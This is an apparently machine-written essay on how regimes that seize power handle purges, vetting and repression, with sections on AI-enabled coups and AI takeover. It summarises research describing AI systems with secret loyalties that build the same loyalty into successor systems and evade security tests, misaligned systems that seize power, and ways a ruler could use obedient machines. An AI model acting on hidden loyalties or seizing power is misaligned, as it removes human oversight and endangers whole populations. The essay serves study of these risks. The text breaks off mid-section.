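# Rule after a takeover: how regimes that seize power by force handle dissent, legitimacy and belief, and what advanced AI would change

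## What a takeover is and what problems it leaves the new ruler

A takeover is the seizure of a state, or of the whole world, by superior force or capability and without the consent of the people ruled. The authority that governs afterwards is a successor regime. Generals, revolutionary parties and foreign armies have all founded successor regimes, and historians and political scientists have written extensively about how these regimes stayed in power. A newer and much smaller literature covers two cases without precedent: a takeover by a handful of people whose AI systems do the work that followers used to do, and a takeover by AI systems themselves. Any claim about rule after either event has to be argued from the older cases, so it matters how those cases work and whom each kind of winner needs.

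### Five kinds of takeover

In a coup, people who already hold office or command troops remove the government but keep the state's institutions. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) cites the Ghanaian officers who ousted President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. A sitting head of government can also seize power slowly, by packing the courts and the legislature until no check remains. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson takes Venezuela as the clearest case of such an "executive coup" in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

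In a social revolution, a movement from outside the government overthrows the rulers and destroys the old state and much of the social order. Fidel Castro's movement took power in Cuba in 1959, dissolved the defeated army and expropriated the large estates. Castro stayed in power for almost half a century. In a foreign occupation, the new ruler is another state with its own base abroad. The American-led coalition that overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 governed Iraq directly for more than a year.

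In an AI-enabled takeover, one person or a small group seizes power using AI systems that obey them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a fictional example in which the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a centralised AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those that run military drones and tanks. Security tests fail to detect it. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

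In an AI takeover, the AI systems hold the power and no human directs them. A human takeover can lead to an AI takeover. Forethought points out that a plotter might unwittingly rely on misaligned systems, whose aims differ from the ones their makers intended, and that such a coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves. The two kinds of takeover differ in who gives the orders, regardless of how much harm they do. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, AI can shift power among people without acting independently, and while behaving exactly as its operators intend.

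### The means of rule

Repression is a government's use of threats, surveillance, arrest or violence to make opposing it more dangerous. Co-optation is buying support with offices, money or privileges. Legitimation is trying to get people to accept that the ruler has a right to rule. Indoctrination, which overlaps with legitimation, is persistently teaching an official doctrine to people who have little access to rival views.

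In *The three pillars of stability*, the political scientist Johannes Gerschewski (2013) explains how autocracies last through repression, co-optation and legitimation. Legitimation keeps ordinary citizens from rising up, repression keeps opponents from organising, and co-optation keeps the elite from splitting. He reserves "co-optation" for elites, so a fuel subsidy for everyone counts as legitimation. So does indoctrination, though he doubts that it can sustain a regime for long. East Germany's rulers began with utopian promises but came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver a better life instead, and citizens noticed the gap between the official claims and what they saw around them.

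A ruler who runs short of one of these can, to some extent, make up for it with another. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Bashar al-Asad froze Syrian electricity prices and raised public salaries. By late April his forces were firing live rounds at demonstrators. Some scholars have therefore treated repression and co-optation as substitutes, which a dictator can combine as he prefers.

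Gerschewski thinks repression, co-optation and legitimation mainly complement one another. Paying off a general deprives the opposition of a potential leader, and fear of prison makes it harder for anyone else to take his place. Repression and legitimation fit together least well. Shooting protesters can lose the regime the support it depends on and so bring out more protesters. In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski argues that no autocrat has the resources to control citizens, opponents and elite all at once, and that stable regimes settle into one of two combinations. Some exaggerate an ideological or ethnic division until harsh treatment of an internal enemy looks justified. Others offer prosperity and public order in return for political apathy, and rely on quieter repression and more patronage. A ruler of the second kind can't simply switch to massacre when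 the economy worsens, because massacre would break that bargain.

Gerschewski tests the scheme on forty-five East Asian regimes since the Second World War. Scholars disagree about how well the three pillars predict survival elsewhere, particularly in autocracies that hold contested elections, and in 2013 he described the evidence that legitimation matters as anecdotal. It is safer to use the framework to list what a new ruler has to attend to than to predict which rulers will last.

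### Two problems of authoritarian rule

Svolik covers the same subject by looking at the threats dictators face. Every dictator faces a threat from the people he excludes from power, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control. Dictators rarely have enough resources to hold those people down alone, so they rule with allies (generals, party bosses, rich families) who may turn on them. Svolik calls this the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

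Svolik's data suggest that insiders threaten authoritarian rulers more than crowds do, although crowds get most of the attention. He looked at every authoritarian leader who held office between 1946 and 2008 and lost it other than through natural death or a constitutional process, and he could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Coups remain the most common kind of exit when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

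These numbers are a limited guide to how long successor regimes will last, for two reasons. First, they cover leaders, and a regime can outlive its leader. Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is one of the 205 cases, and the Soviet state carried on. Second, they exclude leaders who died of natural causes in office. Stalin was one of these, and Svolik thinks this was not due to chance. Most dictators remain in what he calls contested autocracy, where their allies can still credibly threaten rebellion. A few gradually take enough power from their allies to end that threat. These established autocrats tend to lose office by means other than a revolt of their inner circle, as Saddam Hussein did through an invasion and Muammar Qaddafi through an uprising.

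Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that the ruler's bargain with his allies is fragile because no independent authority can make him divide the spoils as he promised. No such authority exists under a dictator, since it would itself be a check on his power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) therefore say that a ruler shares power only when he hands over enough of it that breaking his word would seriously hurt him, and that promises and titles alone don't count.

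Repression makes soldiers more dangerous to the ruler, because they can turn the weapons they use against the opposition on him. A dictator who can't survive without his soldiers ends up bargaining with them. According to Svolik, Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped to avoid this. A ruler who faces a large, armed opposition can't keep his army that weak.

### What superior force does not supply

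A ruler who has just seized power has beaten the people who fought him but doesn't yet know who else opposes him. In the account of coups that Davidson takes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, even the victory depends on soldiers' guesses about who will win. Soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to make their success look certain. They take the radio station, claim the backing of the senior command and occupy a few visible buildings. Sometimes they call the top officers together, announce that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest can't find out what their fellow soldiers think. The silence that follows helps the new ruler, but he can learn little from it about who supports him, because both supporters and frightened people keep quiet.

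Coercion tends to prolong this ignorance. Gerschewski found a 1967 memo in which an East German diplomat in North Korea described a polling booth with an unsharpened pencil. When an elderly woman asked what to do with her ballot, officials marched her to the box and made her put it in unmarked. The regime made sure of the result but gave up anything it might have learned from her vote.

Force is also a poor way to get ordinary work done. Armed men can make a clerk come to the office, but they can't easily tell whether he is working slowly on purpose. Maria Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), counts slow-walking, leaking and refusal among the ways officials quietly check rulers. Force has similar limits across a whole society. Davidson recalls a Ghanaian military government that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic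 government.

A new ruler also depends on the people who carry out orders. Nicolae Ceaușescu still had an army in December 1989, but it was no longer willing to use force against Romanians. Rulers who fear this often promote people for loyalty over talent, and the state governs badly as a result. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky discusses this trade-off in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) and notes that the generals who win wars are also best placed to stage a coup.

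### Ruling without helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence on other people altogether. Because armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, even a dictatorship spreads some power through society. They consider what happens once AI outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can run robots that replace soldiers and labourers. They roughly estimate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain per unit of computation, a leading company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They identify three risk factors.

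One risk is singular loyalty, where AI systems obey a particular leader ahead of the law or the institution. This could happen without a conspiracy. A head of state is often formally the commander of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that military robots follow his orders. Engineers would struggle to specify what a robot should do when a lawful superior gives a doubtful order, and a war scare would cut testing short. The military would then lose the human reluctance to obey illegal orders, which the paper describes as a crucial check on power throughout history.

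Secret loyalty is harder to see, because the system appears to serve its owner while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because too many people would have to be involved. Once AI systems do the research themselves, one executive could order secretly loyal systems to build the same loyalty into their successors, with no engineers involved who could object. Davidson adds in the AXRP interview that corrupting a tenth of an automated force might be enough, provided the rest default to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

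The remaining factor is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials have far better AI than everyone else, they can use it to design weapons, break into other people's systems or plan an ordinary political power grab, even if the army uses no AI. Rising training costs and the practice of withholding the most dangerous capabilities both make exclusive access more likely. The factors also reinforce one another, as the Reeves story shows.

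After the coup, the argument goes, strikes lose their force if AI workers can fill in for the strikers. The leader can then replace his human supporters too, including his closest allies. On Meng, Paine and Powell's reasoning, he would not need to share power, since nobody would be left who could punish him for breaking a promise.

Each of these steps depends on the ones before it, and nobody has observed the later ones, so estimates of the danger are rough. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The author acknowledges that the figure is built from gut estimates.

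Gunitsky, drawing on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, objects that the ruler would still depend on the people who build, maintain and retrain the systems, and couldn't judge their work. These "digital praetorians" could delay a warning by a few hours or blind a camera network at the right moment. A regime that rents its AI from abroad also depends on a foreign company and that company's government. This objection seems right for any AI that needs human engineers, as Gunitsky expects AI will for the foreseeable future. Forethought describes AI that does its own engineering. The two sides therefore disagree less about politics than about how far automation will go, and a regime could depend on human engineers for years before AI takes over their work.

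*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different objection, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure because machines only simulate the loyalty and sense of sacrifice on which such states rely. But if a ruler's machines reliably obey him, it hardly matters whether their loyalty is real. If they don't, he has an alignment problem, and the case begins to turn into an AI takeover.

### When history carries over

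A historical finding applies to rule with or by AI only if its mechanism does not depend on human helpers, or on human weaknesses, that AI would remove. For example, insiders could remove Svolik's 205 leaders because those rulers needed people who had their own ambitions and the means to act on them. If a ruler had an obedient automated army, this mechanism would fail, however strong the historical pattern, but it would still hold for as long as he needed the engineers Gunitsky describes.

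The finding that people hide their opinions from a ruler who might punish them also applies after either kind of AI takeover, because it depends on the fears of the governed, who are still human. The exception is if the ruler acquires a way to learn what people think without relying on them to tell him.

The answer can also differ between the two AI cases. A human dictator with perfect machines still ages and may still trust the wrong adviser. AI rulers might avoid both problems, but if several systems with different aims held power together, they would face the problem Boix and Svolik describe, because no independent authority could enforce their bargains. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a problem will remain. Sixteen of Svolik's dictators fell to foreign powers, which can happen even when every helper is loyal, but a successor regime that ruled the whole world would have no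 foreign powers to fear.

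## How new rulers purge and reuse the old regime's officials

A new ruler inherits officials, judges and soldiers who served his enemy. They know where the records are, how the payroll works and which units can fight. Some of them would also like the old regime back, and they can do a lot of damage without openly refusing an order. The ruler can purge officials, which means removing them because he doubts their loyalty, or vet them, which means screening each one to decide who stays.

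The new ruler has a similar problem with his allies. The officers who helped him take power have just shown that they can overthrow a government, and they may think he owes them a share of power in the new one. Political scientists have better data on how rulers treat these allies than on how they treat ordinary officials, so this section covers the allies first.

### When a purge is safe

Dictators who fear a coup take a risk when they purge their officers, because an officer who sees his dismissal coming can strike first. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 and lost power within hours. Svolik argues that dictators avoid this risk by weakening their allies in secret. But many purges are public. Saddam Hussein typically announced the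 names of officers he suspected and had them executed in front of their colleagues.

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) argues that dictators purge when a coup against them is temporarily unlikely to succeed. In its two-period model, p1 is the chance that a coup would succeed now, and p2 is the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left his officers alone. A purge of size c cuts the later chance to p2/(1 + c). If officers who seize power gain π, a coup now is worth p1π to them. Waiting is worth p2π/(1 + c), because the ruler will later have to offer them at least that much to keep them from rebelling. They therefore tolerate the purge as long as c is at most p2/p1 − 1.

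Suppose a coup has a 10% chance of success now (p1) and would have a 30% chance in a few years (p2). The officers will then tolerate a purge of size 2, which lowers the later chance to 10%, because rebelling today would get them nothing better. After the purge, the ruler can buy them off for a third of what he would otherwise have paid. He will purge them unless doing so costs more than the π(p2 − p1) it saves him. In the model, however, officers who are stronger now than they expect to be later rebel at once, whether or not he purges anyone.

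Sudduth thinks a successful coup temporarily weakens potential plotters in this way. It shows everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler, so doubters don't act against him. Over the following years that information becomes outdated, and plotting becomes feasible again. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three members of the officers' group that had put him in power. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry's side executed him.

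Sudduth tested the argument by using news reports to track purges of the security forces by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Dictators who took power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another coup for roughly their first three years, and they were more likely to purge than other dictators were for roughly their first six. Dictators who came to power in other ways faced a high risk of a coup at the start, when they purged least. Dictators also purged more senior officers when the estimated risk of a coup fell below what was normal for their country.

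Once the coup is over, most victims of these early purges seem to come from the ruler's own side. Sudduth found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, and in 303 of those the ruler removed officers for some reason other than their ties to the previous government. She leaves out officers who fought the new ruler during the coup itself, so her count understates purges of the losing side.

The evidence for her mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Nobody can observe the chance that a coup would succeed, so she estimates it statistically, partly from how the ruler took power and how long ago. An older finding also fits poorly with hers. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) cites John Londregan and Keith Poole's finding that a successful coup makes another one more likely for up to six years. Coup-prone countries may well have more coups overall while each new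 ruler is safe for a short period, but a ruler would be unwise to assume that he has three years of safety.

A ruler who purges the army to protect himself may also make it less useful for repression, a drawback that Sudduth's model doesn't spell out. *Purging Militaries* introduces a larger successor to her dataset, which records 1,007 purges and covers 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005, including those who purged no one. Governments that had removed more than 100 officers in a single purge within the past five years went on to kill fewer civilians, though such purges didn't change whether a government killed any at all. Smaller purges made no clear difference, and neither did purges that reached the top commanders. The drop in killings is a bit surprising, since a ruler who promotes loyalists should get officers who are more willing to shoot. The paper suggests, though its data can't confirm,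 that middle and junior officers carry out the repression and that a mass purge leaves them resentful and poorly led.

### Which allies the ruler removes

In July 1968, Brigadier Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, led the coup that brought the Baath party to power in Iraq. Al-Bakr became president, and the generals took the defence and interior ministries. Within a few years he had removed both. Al-Tikriti went into exile and was assassinated in Kuwait, while Ammash became an ambassador.

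To find out whether this is typical, Goldring and Matthews traced the careers of 289 people who sat on 32 juntas, politburos and similar ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all created by coups that replaced the whole ruling group. They count a person as purged only if the dictator removed him from the ruling body and he also lost every other powerful post. By this definition, dictators purged 31 of the 289.

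On this argument, a ruler weighs how much he needs someone against how dangerous that person is. Commanders and security chiefs protect him from popular uprisings and foreign enemies, so the ruler is reluctant to remove them. Someone who played a major role in the original coup is more dangerous, because he has shown that he will turn on an incumbent and has a strong claim to a share of power.

| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged | Share purged |
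|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security, key plotter | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Military or security, not a key plotter | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Civilian, not a key plotter | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |

Soldiers and security men who played a leading part in the coup were removed at almost five times the rate of those who did not. The gap widens once Goldring and Matthews control for factors such as time in office and failed coups. They estimate the yearly risk of a purge at about 6.4% for a military plotter and 0.5% for other military men.

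They had expected civilian plotters to fare worst, because such men are threatening but command no troops. The data don't support this, but nine cases are too few to settle the question. Five of the nine belonged to the Czechoslovak communist leadership of 1948, which took power as a party and mostly stayed together. Another was Hafizullah Amin in Afghanistan. President Nur Muhammad Taraki did not purge him, and Amin later had Taraki killed.

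Goldring and Matthews picked the 32 bodies for variety and available records, so the percentages may not hold for coups in general. The results barely change, though, when they drop any one body. A ruler who followed the pattern would still not be safe. Saddam Hussein doesn't count as a key plotter because he had only a minor role in the 1968 coup, but he persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was dangerous, and in 1979 he forced al-Bakr to hand over all his offices.

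### Screening a whole population: denazification

A dictator has few enough generals to judge them one by one, but a ruler who distrusts an entire civil service has to either dissolve whole institutions or find a way to judge individuals in bulk. *Accountability by Numbers* (2019), which introduces a dataset on how countries deal with former rulers' personnel, treats dissolving institutions and screening individuals as distinct policies. East Germany's last communist government dissolved its secret police, the Stasi. The interior ministry took over the Stasi's buildings but none of its staff. Albania's 1995 law barred former politburo members and police informers from high office, except those who had publicly broken with the official line. Earlier studies often treated the two policies as one, and the paper suggests this may be why they found so little effect from either.

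The Allies tried to judge individuals on an unprecedented scale. Dack (2023), in *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany*, traces the system to the spring of 1944, when American and British civilians working for the Allied command drafted a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*. The first version had 78 questions, and the American version of May 1945 had 131 over six pages.

Anyone who wanted a responsible job in government or a leading private firm had to fill in the questionnaire. Applicants listed their education, military service, finances and membership in the Nazi party, the SS, the SA and 29 other organisations. A warning at the top threatened them with a military tribunal for false or incomplete answers. They could attach a curriculum vitae and supporting statements, and they submitted millions of pages of these. Officials checked the answers against captured party files. Some answers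 led to automatic dismissal or arrest. Officials sorted the remaining applicants by their degree of involvement with Nazism, and these applicants could also lose their jobs or be kept out of influential work.

More than 20 million people completed at least one form, and officials in the American zone handled most of the forms. The workload soon overwhelmed the Americans. According to the German-American research institute AICGS (2011), some military government officials and their German appointees also complained that dismissals were stopping agencies from doing their work. In March 1946 the Americans handed the job to German tribunals under their supervision.

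The tribunals included former resistance members and trade unionists as well as judges. Under the law of 5 March 1946, they placed each person in one of five categories, which the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin lists as major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and exonerated persons. The Americans also introduced a shorter registration form for every adult, which more than 13 million people completed.

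Few of these people ever received a serious penalty. German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)* reproduces the official count for the American zone up to August 1949. The law applied to 3,623,112 people. The tribunals dealt with 950,126 of them, and amnesties covered 2,504,686. The tribunals placed 2.5% of the people they examined closely, roughly 24,000, in the two worst categories. The French zone reported 0.1%. The British figures aren't comparable, because the military government there handled those two categories itself and did not publish the results.

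West Germany then reversed much of what remained of the purge. Dack reports that amnesty laws in 1949 and 1954 brought hundreds of thousands of former Nazis back into the workforce. A 1951 law let dismissed civil servants return to government service, and 39,000 had done so by 1953, not counting the railways and the post office, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan source. The country's highest court held that officials dismissed by the occupiers, most of whom had already returned to work, had only been suspended. JTA's *German Court Rules on Reinstatement of Dismissed Nazi Officials* reported that this entitled them to seniority and pension rights for the years they had missed.

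Most historians have called denazification a failure. Dack partly disagrees, and he objects to judging the programme by how many people lost or regained their jobs. He grants that the questionnaire was a clumsy way to judge people, but argues that it permanently disrupted many Nazi careers and forced millions of ordinary Germans to account for what they had done. It also gave them practice in telling a life story in which they had never been Nazis, which he thinks helped make Nazism unacceptable in public.

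That objection is reasonable if the aim was to discredit an ideology. But the job figures are the right evidence on whether a new government can run a modern state without the old officials, and they suggest that the occupiers could not do it for long. The occupiers lacked the staff to process the forms and replace the people they dismissed. And once Germans could vote again, they elected a government that wanted the dismissed officials back.

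### Dissolving the institutions: Iraq and Syria

In Iraq, the American-led occupation moved much faster. The Coalition Provisional Authority, headed by the diplomat Paul Bremer, issued its first two orders in May 2003. Order 1 removed everyone in the top four ranks of the Baath party from public employment. It also removed ordinary full members from the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. The authority could grant exceptions. Order 2 dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Tens of thousands of people lost their posts under the first order and several hundred thousand under the second.

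Critics blame these orders for much of the insurgency that followed. They argue that the occupiers humiliated many men with military training, cut off their income and left them with access to weapons, while the ministries lost the managers who knew how to run them. Bremer argued that the army had already gone home by the time he dissolved it, and that recalling it would have enraged the Shia and Kurdish Iraqis it had persecuted. The authority also began paying former soldiers a stipend within weeks, so loss of income can't be the whole explanation. The critics' explanation is still plausible, because dissolving an army removes its chain of command but leaves its members with their skills and a new grievance. How much of the insurgency the orders caused is uncertain, since their effects are hard to separate from those of everything else that went wrong in 2003, including the looting and the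 small size of the occupying force.

Syria's new rulers faced the same choice after rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus in December 2024 and Bashar al-Asad fled. At first they leaned towards reusing Asad's officials. They left his prime minister in place for a short handover, told civil servants to keep working and offered conscripts an amnesty. They also opened "settlement" centres, where former soldiers and police handed in their weapons and received temporary papers. In January 2025 they formally dissolved the army, the security agencies and the Baath party, and made the rebel commander Ahmed al-Sharaa interim president.

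The settlements did not bring peace to the coast, home to many of the Alawite minority from which Asad had drawn his officers. In March 2025, armed loyalists of the old regime attacked the new security forces there. Government troops and allied factions responded with days of killing in which well over a thousand people died, most of them civilians. A settlement card, which records that a man has surrendered his rifle, gives him little protection against armed groups who judge him by his community. A government that has just dissolved the old army has to rely on those groups to keep order.

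### If software does the officials' work

Much of this history happened because rulers needed officials they didn't trust. If software could assess taxes, run the payroll and draft regulations, the complaint that dismissals were bringing German agencies to a halt would be much weaker, and a ruler could carry out a far larger purge. He would still need the old officials for a time, because a lot of what they know isn't in the files, but he could dismiss them afterward.

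Software would also make vetting less work. Language models could read 20 million questionnaires with their attachments and compare them with party records, which the staff of 1945 could not do. They would be less help in working out whether a man joined the party from conviction or to keep his job, since the files may not contain the answer. The second German obstacle might also disappear, because a ruler who never holds a free election has no voters to demand that he take the dismissed officials back.

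In Goldring and Matthews's sample, rulers were least likely to remove commanders and security chiefs who had no leading role in the takeover. Goldring and Matthews explain this by saying that rulers need these officials for protection. On that reasoning, these officials have the most to lose if automated forces can protect rulers instead, because rulers would no longer have that reason to keep them.

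Before that point, though, automation could provoke the coup it is supposed to prevent. In Sudduth's model, officers tolerate a purge because they expect to grow stronger later. Officers who watch a ruler build an army of obedient machines would expect only to grow weaker. If a coup has a 30% chance of succeeding today and will have a 5% chance once the machines arrive, the model implies that they should act now. The model leaves out the risk of execution after a failed coup, which would probably keep many officers quiet anyway. But a ruler who understood the danger would automate in secret, or start right after taking power, when his officers are least able to organise. Forethought's fictional Dr Reeves avoids the problem because the hidden loyalties are in place before any general knows about them.

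Automation would also change which allies threaten a new ruler. In an AI-enabled takeover, the key plotters would be the systems that planned the operation and broke into the army's networks, and they would have shown that they can topple a government. A dictator who relied on generals could remove one like al-Tikriti and appoint another, but a ruler with no source of power besides these systems can't easily shut them down. If he orders them to build their own replacements, he has to trust them to do it honestly. He could ask human engineers to check the work, but he would then depend on those engineers, as Gunitsky expects.

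## When repression silences dissent and when it provokes it

Purges and vetting deal with people who served the old regime or helped to overthrow it. A new ruler also has to govern everyone else, and many of them may want him gone. Captain Dadis Camara took power in Guinea in December 2008, a day after the death of its long-time dictator, Lansana Conté. Some Guineans welcomed the coup as a relief from Conté's rule. Reports of arbitrary arrests followed within months, and in September 2009 the security forces killed more than 150 people protesting against Camara's government.

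A ruler who orders such a killing usually hopes to frighten everyone else into staying at home. Sometimes this works, but sometimes the killing brings out people who had never protested before and leaves him with more opponents than before.

### Repression after a coup

Repression tends to rise after a coup that replaces one dictatorship with another. In data through 2010, countries score worse on an index of human rights abuses in the year after such a coup than in the year before. They score better after coups that lead to democracy, though this is clear only for coups since the end of the Cold War.

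Counts of civilian deaths are weaker evidence for the pattern. Of 49 successful and failed coups against dictatorships between 1990 and 2014, only one was followed by a fall in government killings over the next twelve months. But the number of killings often didn't change, and only seven of the coups installed a new dictatorship.

Arnon and Curtice (2019), in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, suggest two reasons why governments turn to repression after a coup. A coup leaves everyone unsure how strong the government is, so the government uses repression to show its strength and deter the people it has shut out of power. It also takes revenge, and its victims' allies may retaliate. In data from 1980 to 2015, governments showed less respect for physical integrity rights (freedom from torture, political killing, disappearance and political imprisonment) after both successful and failed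 coups. The retaliation lasted longer after failed coups, which Arnon and Curtice attribute to the difficulty of working out whom to punish.

Carey (2000), *A Global Analysis of the Effect of Political Regime Changes*, found that regime change in general did not change the level of repression in 147 countries between 1977 and 1993. This result is still compatible with a rise in repression after takeovers, because an average over changes with opposite effects can easily be near zero. Carey's regime changes include moves towards democracy, which reduced repression during the transition, and moves from democracy to anocracy, a mixture of democratic and autocratic rule, which increased it.

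Pfaff and Bjørnskov (2021), in *Differences matter*, studied coups from 1960 to 2010 and found that respect for physical integrity rights fell when an autocratic regime overthrew a democratic one, though the effect faded with time. They also found that civilian-led autocracies were more repressive than military ones in the year after taking power. This is a little surprising, since soldiers control the weapons. Civilian leaders may feel less sure that the army will protect them, but this is a guess.

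### Who is responding to whom

Regimes may use repression after a coup to respond to resistance or to prevent it. Most research has assumed the first. The most stable finding in the field is that governments answer threats with repression, which Davenport (2007), in *State Repression and Political Order*, calls the "law of coercive responsiveness". Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, review about forty years of quantitative work and conclude that dissent always increases repression.

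The effect of repression on dissent is much less settled. Davenport and Loyle list some studies in which repression increased dissent, others in which it reduced dissent, and others in which the effect depended on the political and economic setting. In some cases, repression reduced dissent only after a delay. In others, dissidents switched from one form of protest to another. At least one study found no effect.

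Researchers usually compare the amount of dissent before and after an act of repression, but a crowd that grows after a shooting might have grown anyway. Sun, Tyson and Ritter (2024) therefore count dissent as backlash only if people take part who would have stayed away had they not seen the repression and considered what it meant for them. Nobody can observe what those people would otherwise have done, so researchers have to infer it.

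*Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad 2016) points out a similar weakness in the law of coercive responsiveness. Governments and dissidents act on what they expect from each other. If a ruler hears that a march is planned for Friday, he can arrest the organisers on Thursday. If the march then doesn't happen, a researcher who counts events records repression without dissent. If people still march, knowing the danger, the arrests have failed to stop them, and more repression is no longer obviously the ruler's best response.

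Ritter and Conrad tried to get around this by using rainfall as what economists call an instrument. They reasoned that rain affects whether people come out to protest but gives the government no separate reason to repress them. If so, researchers can use the changes in dissent caused by rain to estimate how dissent affects repression. They applied the method to millions of daily observations of African provinces and 385,440 of US states.

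The article contained two statistical errors, one of which left organised dissent out of the African count. Ritter and Monroe (2024) corrected both and reported that their conclusions stood (Conrad now publishes as Monroe). These are the corrected estimates of how much an increase in dissent raises repression:

| Sample | Method | Effect of dissent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| African provinces | Simple regression | 0.233 | 0.003 |
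| African provinces | Rainfall | −0.088 | 0.092 |
| African non-democracies | Rainfall | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| African democracies | Rainfall | 0.271 | 0.067 |
| US states | Simple regression | 0.251 | 0.010 |
| US states | Rainfall | 0.297 | 0.070 |

The simple regression for Africa fits the familiar law that governments respond to dissent with repression. When rainfall is used as an instrument for dissent, the effect disappears in the non-democracies but remains in the democracies and in the United States. On Ritter and Conrad's account, a government that represses in advance does much of its repression before anyone marches, so the protests that do occur are a poor guide to what it will do next. The missing effect therefore doesn't mean that dictators tolerate protest.

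The method itself is open to doubt. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 ways weather might affect an outcome other than through the route a researcher has in mind. Heavy rain can ruin a harvest, for example, or keep the police in their barracks. In the corrected tables, once the model accounts for annual rainfall, more rain goes with less dissent in the African non-democracies but with more dissent in the African democracies and the United States. That doesn't fit a simple story in which rain keeps protesters at home. Ritter and Conrad's warning about preventive repression is convincing even if their estimate of it is not, because the warning depends only on the assumption that rulers look ahead.

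A successor regime whose capital has few shootings and no protests may be popular, or it may have arrested every organiser in its first week.

### Punishing the right people

A ruler who wants to deter opponents has to make opposition more dangerous than obedience. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas builds his account of wartime violence on this point in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Selective repression punishes people for what they individually did. Indiscriminate repression punishes them for where they live or which group they belong to, so obedience gives them little protection.

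In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 50 are rebels and 950 are bystanders. The ruler punishes 50 people and, because he has good informants, 40 of them are rebels. A rebel then has an 80% chance of being punished (40 out of 50), while a bystander has a chance of about 1% (10 out of 950). A young man thinking of joining the rebels can see that it would make him roughly 76 times as likely to be punished.

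Now suppose the ruler doesn't know who the rebels are and picks 50 people at random. Everyone in the village has a 5% chance of punishment. On average he punishes two or three rebels and 47 or 48 bystanders, so the young man is no safer for staying out of the rebellion. If the rebels can hide half their members whenever soldiers come, a rebel's risk drops to about 2.5%. Joining them is then safer than staying out, whether or not he is angry at what the soldiers did.

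Rulers still resort to random punishment because good information is hard to get. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works*, notes that building a network of informants is slow and expensive, and that few people will inform unless it is safe. Rough terrain and differences of language or ethnicity make recruiting informants harder. These obstacles are worst for new rulers, especially foreign ones. Surveillance can supply some of the same information, though with more noise.

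The best-known evidence that indiscriminate violence does not always backfire comes from Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist rebels from 1999. Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages that it had not. Rebel attacks fell in the shelled villages relative to the others. Zhukov cites Lyall's study among the evidence that repression can deter.

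The invented village suggests one way to reconcile the two. A ruler with no information about who the rebels are can still give each of them an 80% chance of punishment by punishing 800 people, but 760 of the people he killed or imprisoned would be bystanders. "Violence is a substitute for information", as Zhukov puts it, so whether repression silences dissent would depend on how much violence a ruler is able to use.

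### The threshold

Zhukov imagines a government and a rebel group competing for the cooperation of civilians who mainly want to survive. Each side needs food, recruits and information from them, and each tries to make helping the other side too dangerous. Suppose three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, while only one of every four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must fire three times as many bullets to keep the losses even, and most of the extra bullets may hit people who support neither side.

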